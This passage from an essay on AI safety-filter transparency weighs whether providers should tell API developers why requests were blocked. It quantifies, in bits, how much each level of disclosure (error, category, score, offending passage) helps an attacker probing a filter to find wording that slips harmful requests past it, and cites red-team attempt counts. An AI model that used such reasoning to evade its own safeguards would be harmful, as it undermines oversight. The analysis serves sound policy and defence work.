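An AI provider could likewise publish a list of the few categories in which it will not explain a block, so that users would at least know when not to expect an explanation. Anthropic mentioned its hidden safeguard for Fable 5 only deep in the system card, which would hardly have counted as setting it out clearly.

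### Do explanations change what people do?

The laws and principles treat an explanation mainly as something the user deserves. Explanations may also reduce future violations, as Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) found in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, a study of 32 million posts on the discussion site Reddit. The volunteers who moderate most of Reddit's communities explain some removals but not others. The researchers sorted the explanations by topic and used regression models to link them to users' later behaviour.

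When moderators explained a removal, they were less likely to have to remove the user's later posts. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. The second result is encouraging for APIs, where a program writes every error message.

The study was observational, however. Moderators chose when to explain, and they may have made more effort with newcomers who seemed willing to learn. Communities that explain their decisions may also have clearer rules or more patient moderators. Statistical controls can reduce the effect of these differences but can't rule it out, so the link may be partly due to who received the explanations.

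A later study, *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2024), extends this work to people who saw explanations addressed to others. It covers 85.5 million posts from two large Reddit communities over 13 months, and compares these bystanders with similar users who saw no such explanations. The bystanders went on to post and interact more. This suggests that public explanations don't scare people away, but API errors are private, so other developers wouldn't see the explanations.

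The Reddit result is also harder to interpret for a safety filter. If a developer gets fewer blocks after an explanation, they may have removed an ambiguous phrase or found wording that gets a harmful request past the filter. Moderators can tell which happened by reading the later posts, but a provider can't tell from a count of blocks alone. To find out, it could give the category to a random half of its developers and only a plain safety code to the rest, then have reviewers check a sample of the reworded requests that got through.

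## What a notice gives away and what silence costs

The case for withholding the reason for a safety block has three premises:

1. A notice helps someone who is probing the filter.
2. A vague response denies them that help.
3. The harm this prevents is greater than the cost to honest developers.

Anthropic's defence of its hidden safeguard for Fable 5, as Willison quotes it, starts from the first premise: "Visible safeguards can be probed". Vague login errors are based on the same reasoning. The argument depends on all three premises, and how well they hold varies with the kind of silence, because a generic error hides much less than a secretly weakened answer.

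### Pits and cameras

The first premise is true of any filter that people can try more than once. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees the fall learns to walk around the pit and can tell others. A hidden camera stays secret much longer, because a trespasser can pass it many times without learning that it is there.

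A safety block shows the sender that a particular text doesn't get through, while silent degradation is harder to notice. Swire, a law professor, examined when secrecy helps security in a 2004 article. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, secrecy is far less effective when attackers can probe a defence repeatedly and learn from each attempt, as they can with firewalls and mass-market software. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* adds Swire's point that secrecy makes more sense when probing is impossible, expensive or pointless.

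Each API request costs an attacker very little, as does each attempt on a firewall, but getting past a safety filter may take a great many requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts against a recent Anthropic filter for weapons-related questions. A single notice therefore helps an attacker little, and a provider can limit how many notices an attacker collects. Swire points out that defenders can also change their defenses between attacks, which for an AI provider means retraining the filter.

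### What each level of disclosure adds

The second premise is weaker. Someone who gets no answer knows that something failed, and can find out more by trying again. Suppose that temporary faults, such as overloads, hit 1 per cent of requests independently. The chance of three such faults in a row is one in a million, so anyone who gets nothing three times can more or less rule out bad luck.

Real failure rates are a little higher. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which uses data from the monitoring company's customers, found errors in 5 per cent of calls to language models in February 2026 and 2 per cent in March. Rate limits caused 60 per cent of the February errors and almost a third of those in March, but their own status code, 429, distinguishes them from safety blocks. Without rate limits, the error rates fall to 2 per cent and roughly 1.4 per cent. Some of the remaining errors must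 be malformed requests or safety blocks, so 1 per cent is a fair guess for temporary faults. Even at 2 per cent, three temporary faults in a row would happen by chance only once in 125,000 tries.

The assumption that failures are independent is shakier. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro with empty response.text*, Hughes described a program that waited about a minute after each empty answer, tried again, and got another. Later in the thread, a developer's log shows a program still receiving nothing on its 23rd attempt and running out of quota on its 24th. Nobody in the thread traced these failures to a safety filter, so anyone relying on a count of failures would have blamed a filter without good evidence. A harmless request sent at the same time can rule out a general outage, but not a fault that affects only some prompts.

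A generic error hides the safety filter mainly from people who aren't trying to get around it. An attacker can still infer a block from repeated failures, while an honest developer has more reason to suspect a bug in their own code. Suppose bugs make 1 per cent of requests fail every time, and the filter blocks 0.03 per cent of honest requests and 90 per cent of malicious ones. After three failures, the honest developer should put the chance of a safety block at only about 3 per cent, and can reasonably look for a bug first. The attacker should put it at about 99 per cent.

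Information theory measures such differences in bits. Learning which of two equally likely things is true provides one bit, and more surprising news provides more. On the assumptions above, the words "blocked for safety" give the honest developer about 5 bits and the attacker about 0.02. The later levels give an attacker more:

| Level | What it adds for an attacker | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Generic error | At most 1 bit | The request either worked or failed |
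| "Blocked for safety" | About 0.02 bits | The attacker was already 99 per cent sure |
| Category | At most 2.6 bits | Six possible values |
| Score | At most 6.7 bits for each score | 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00 |
| Offending passage | About 13 bits | 10,000 possible starting points in a long prompt |

The figure for categories uses Anthropic's scheme, which has five named categories and a null value. If all six values were equally likely, the category would provide log2(6), or about 2.6 bits. But people who ask about dangerous pathogens can guess that the category will be `bio`. If they are 90 per cent sure and consider the other five values equally likely, the category adds only 0.7 bits on average. The category is more useful to a developer whose end users ask about many subjects, and who may not have seen the question before the request failed.

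Scores are riskier than labels mainly because they can be ranked. If a filter blocks everything that scores 0.5 or more, prompts that score 0.95 and 0.52 get the same label, but the scores show that the second almost passed. Azure's severity ratings reveal less. Under the default settings, a category of harm that causes a block can only be rated medium or high, so the rating adds at most one bit of information.

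Naming the passage that triggered the filter adds more bits of information than any other level in the table, and it may also be what an honest developer with a long document needs most. Bits measure how far a response narrows the possibilities, not how much harm someone could do with the result, so they rank the levels only roughly.

### Why silent degradation hides the most

Silent degradation removes even the first row of that table. The original request and a retry both return ordinary-looking answers, so an attacker has no failures to count. The second premise is strongest in this case because the attacker has to judge the quality of the answers instead, which requires more answers and something to compare them with.

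But the comparison with a camera doesn't hold for honest users, because a camera doesn't affect passers-by, while a weakened answer harms everyone who relies on it. A developer who gets an error knows not to use the result, but may unknowingly build on a weakened answer.

An unannounced drop in quality can take weeks to explain, as it did with Claude Code in early 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the problems to three overlapping product changes, none of them a safety filter. Each affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users described very different symptoms. Finding the cause took six weeks even though many people were affected and Anthropic could inspect its own systems. A safeguard that weakened only 0.03 per cent of answers would leave users with far fewer cases to compare.

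Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a security measure from a commercial one. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted by Goldman, wrote that the hidden safeguard in Fable 5 strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify "monopolistic behavior by labs". Swire predicted in 2001 that companies with monopoly power would hide more about their systems than was good for society. Neither point proves that Anthropic had a commercial motive, but a provider that hides its decisions can do little to rebut the charge.

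### Who receives the notices

The third premise depends partly on who would read the notices. In a hypothetical example, 10 out of 1,000,000 requests are malicious. The filter catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 0.03 per cent of the rest, or about 300. The provider then sends about 309 notices, and only 9, or about 3 per cent, reach attackers.

The number of malicious requests is a guess. The 0.03 per cent is Anthropic's estimate of all the traffic its hidden safeguard affected, not only false positives. Other published figures are mostly higher. The four filters that Cunningham and colleagues compared refused between 0.036 and 0.073 per cent of real traffic, and an earlier generation refused 0.38 per cent. Fable 5's visible safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, according to The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). A session can contain many requests, so 5 per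 cent of requests is an extreme case.

| What changes | Notices to attackers | Notices to honest developers | Attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 300 | 2.9% |
| The filter flags 0.38 per cent of all requests | 9 | 3,791 | 0.2% |
| The filter flags 5 per cent of all requests | 9 | 49,991 | 0.02% |
| 333 requests are malicious | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| 1,000 requests are malicious | 900 | 300 | 75% |
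| The filter wrongly flags only 0.0009 per cent | 9 | 9 | 50% |

Attackers would receive most of the notices only if malicious requests were more than 33 times as common as assumed, or false positives more than 33 times as rare. False positives could become that rare as filters improve.

One determined attacker could cause the first. If someone added 198,000 malicious attempts to the million requests and the filter blocked 90 per cent of them, the attacker would receive about 178,000 notices and everyone else would receive 300. But the attacker's notices would go to one account or a small group, which would stand out. False positives also cluster, since one awkward product name can set off a filter all day, but rarely on that scale.

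The rate of false positives can also rise suddenly. Vaughan (2026), in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, describes a faulty change to a safety check in Codex on 9 July 2026 that made the check treat ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as attempts to steal data. While such a fault lasts, nearly every notice goes to someone who has done nothing wrong.

### From one glance to 19 days

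How much time silence wastes is harder to estimate, because developers rarely record their hours. A few documented cases give a range.

Azure's blocking of a gas detection tube was among the easier cases to diagnose, because the error was detailed enough for dw-eastwind to recognise the false positive before asking anyone for help. In *Ask HN* (2026), a Codex subscriber had no such error and had to find the switch in the logs. The switch happened in the afternoon and the log entry dates from 20:41 that evening, so the search took hours at most, but the subscriber had to suspect a switch and know where to look.

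At the high end, an unexplained block can take weeks to resolve. Nell (2025), in *OpenAI Access Blocked*, asked on 3 September what had caused Azure to block a whole account during a test of various prompts. The error message mentioned only behaviour that might violate the content policy. On 22 September, 19 days later, a Microsoft moderator confirmed that the account was working again and that Microsoft had improved the filter, but did not identify the cause.

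Those 19 days are elapsed time, not working time, and a clearer error would have saved only some of them, because Microsoft would still have had to lift the block. People also tend to post on forums when a problem is unusually hard to solve. A few hours is a more reasonable guess than several weeks for the time a developer loses to a single unexplained block.

Some developers never find out why their requests failed. Hughes suspected an overload, then the prompt, then Google's Python library. The same code and prompt worked in Colab, Google's online programming environment, which seemed to point to a problem on Hughes's own computer. Then another developer reported the same problem with plain Java requests, so the Python library was unlikely to be the whole explanation. Several people in the thread wondered whether they were paying for the empty answers.

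Silence about safety blocks also makes ordinary faults harder to diagnose, because developers who know that some blocks are invisible can suspect one behind any empty answer. In the Google forum thread *Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview*, developers had switched off every adjustable filter and still got empty answers with the finish reason `STOP`, which normally marks a complete answer. One reply confidently blamed a hidden layer intercepting the output and suggested removing personal information. Another developer later reported that the problem went away after they lowered the model's thinking level from high to medium. That may not explain every case in the thread, but anyone who followed the first suggestion might have removed names from their data when the cause was a setting.

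### How large would the harm have to be?

A rough calculation can compare these costs with the harm. Suppose the 300 false positives lead to 30 separate investigations, because many come from the same few applications, and each investigation takes four hours longer without a notice, at $100 an hour. Silence then costs honest developers $12,000 per million requests. To justify that cost, withholding the nine notices to attackers would have to prevent an average of about $1,300 of harm per notice.

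Telling a spammer that a filter blocked the request seems unlikely to do enough harm to outweigh the benefit of notices to honest people. But if an attack with a biological weapon would do $10 billion of damage, a notice to someone seeking help with one would only have to raise the probability of the attack by about one in 7.5 million. Supporters of secrecy can therefore accept that 97 per cent of notices go to honest people and still argue that the other 3 per cent matter more.

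But a notice does harm only through information that an attacker couldn't have worked out without it. An attacker who is already 99 per cent sure that a filter blocked the request learns almost nothing from the word "safety", even if the request was extremely dangerous. Replacing that word with a generic error prevents very little harm and still costs the full $12,000. A score gives the attacker more information, so withholding it is much easier to justify, and most honest developers can manage without one. Silent degradation may prevent more harm than a generic error does, but it would waste far more than four extra hours.

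### Other defences against probing

Providers can also make probing harder without hiding the reason for a block, most directly by limiting how many blocked requests an account can send. Suppose the limit is 100 a day. An application with 100,000 daily requests and a false-positive rate of 0.03 per cent would expect about 30 false positives a day, so it would stay well below the limit on most days. An attacker who needed 198,000 attempts, all of them blocked, would take almost five and a half years with one account but only 20 days with 100, so the limit works only if the provider makes it hard to open many accounts. Ordinary rate limits, which under Anthropic's rules also count refusals, are less targeted because they slow legitimate requests as much as blocked ones.

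Account enforcement goes further: the provider looks for a pattern and restricts the user behind it. OpenAI does this in its API for suspected hacking, and still returns a named error when it cuts off access. In Codex, according to Vaughan, repeated flags can lead OpenAI to reroute all of a user's requests until the user qualifies for Trusted Access or the restriction ends. Account enforcement deals with persistent attackers better than a vague error does, but a mistake does much more harm.

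Vidibor (2025), in *AzureOpenAI Error*, reported that Azure had blocked a company's live traffic the day before a launch. The company had been running a load test, which checks whether a system can handle many requests at once, and a Microsoft moderator thought the test had looked like abuse. Another customer, Nell, had received the same message earlier that day, so the cause could also have been a fault at Microsoft. Neither customer could tell which it was from the error message.

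A provider that intends to suspend developers for repeated blocks has a stronger reason to report each one. A developer who doesn't know that requests are triggering a filter can't fix the application before it reaches the suspension threshold.

Charging for refusals is a weaker deterrent because 198,000 refused requests of 500 tokens each would cost only about $990 at Fable 5.1's price.

In its announcement of Trusted Access, OpenAI gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from someone repairing their software or from someone planning to attack it. No filter can tell which from the text alone, but checking who is asking can separate the two. OpenAI concedes that restrictions have long "created friction for good-faith work". It now has several levels of vetted access. Verifying one's identity does not by itself unlock the specialist cybersecurity models,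 and customers of the strongest, GPT-6 Cyber, must also register the internet addresses they will use.

Vetting could also reduce the share of notices that go to attackers. If only one request in a million from approved customers were malicious, attackers would receive about 0.3 per cent of the notices instead of 3 per cent, and the provider would know who they were. The provider could more safely show approved customers scores or the passage that triggered the filter. But approval takes time, and criminals can steal an approved account. Vetting does little for developers outside the specialist fields. The developer of a household chemicals application has no obvious reason to apply for a security programme, and may not discover that a filter is the problem unless the error message identifies it.
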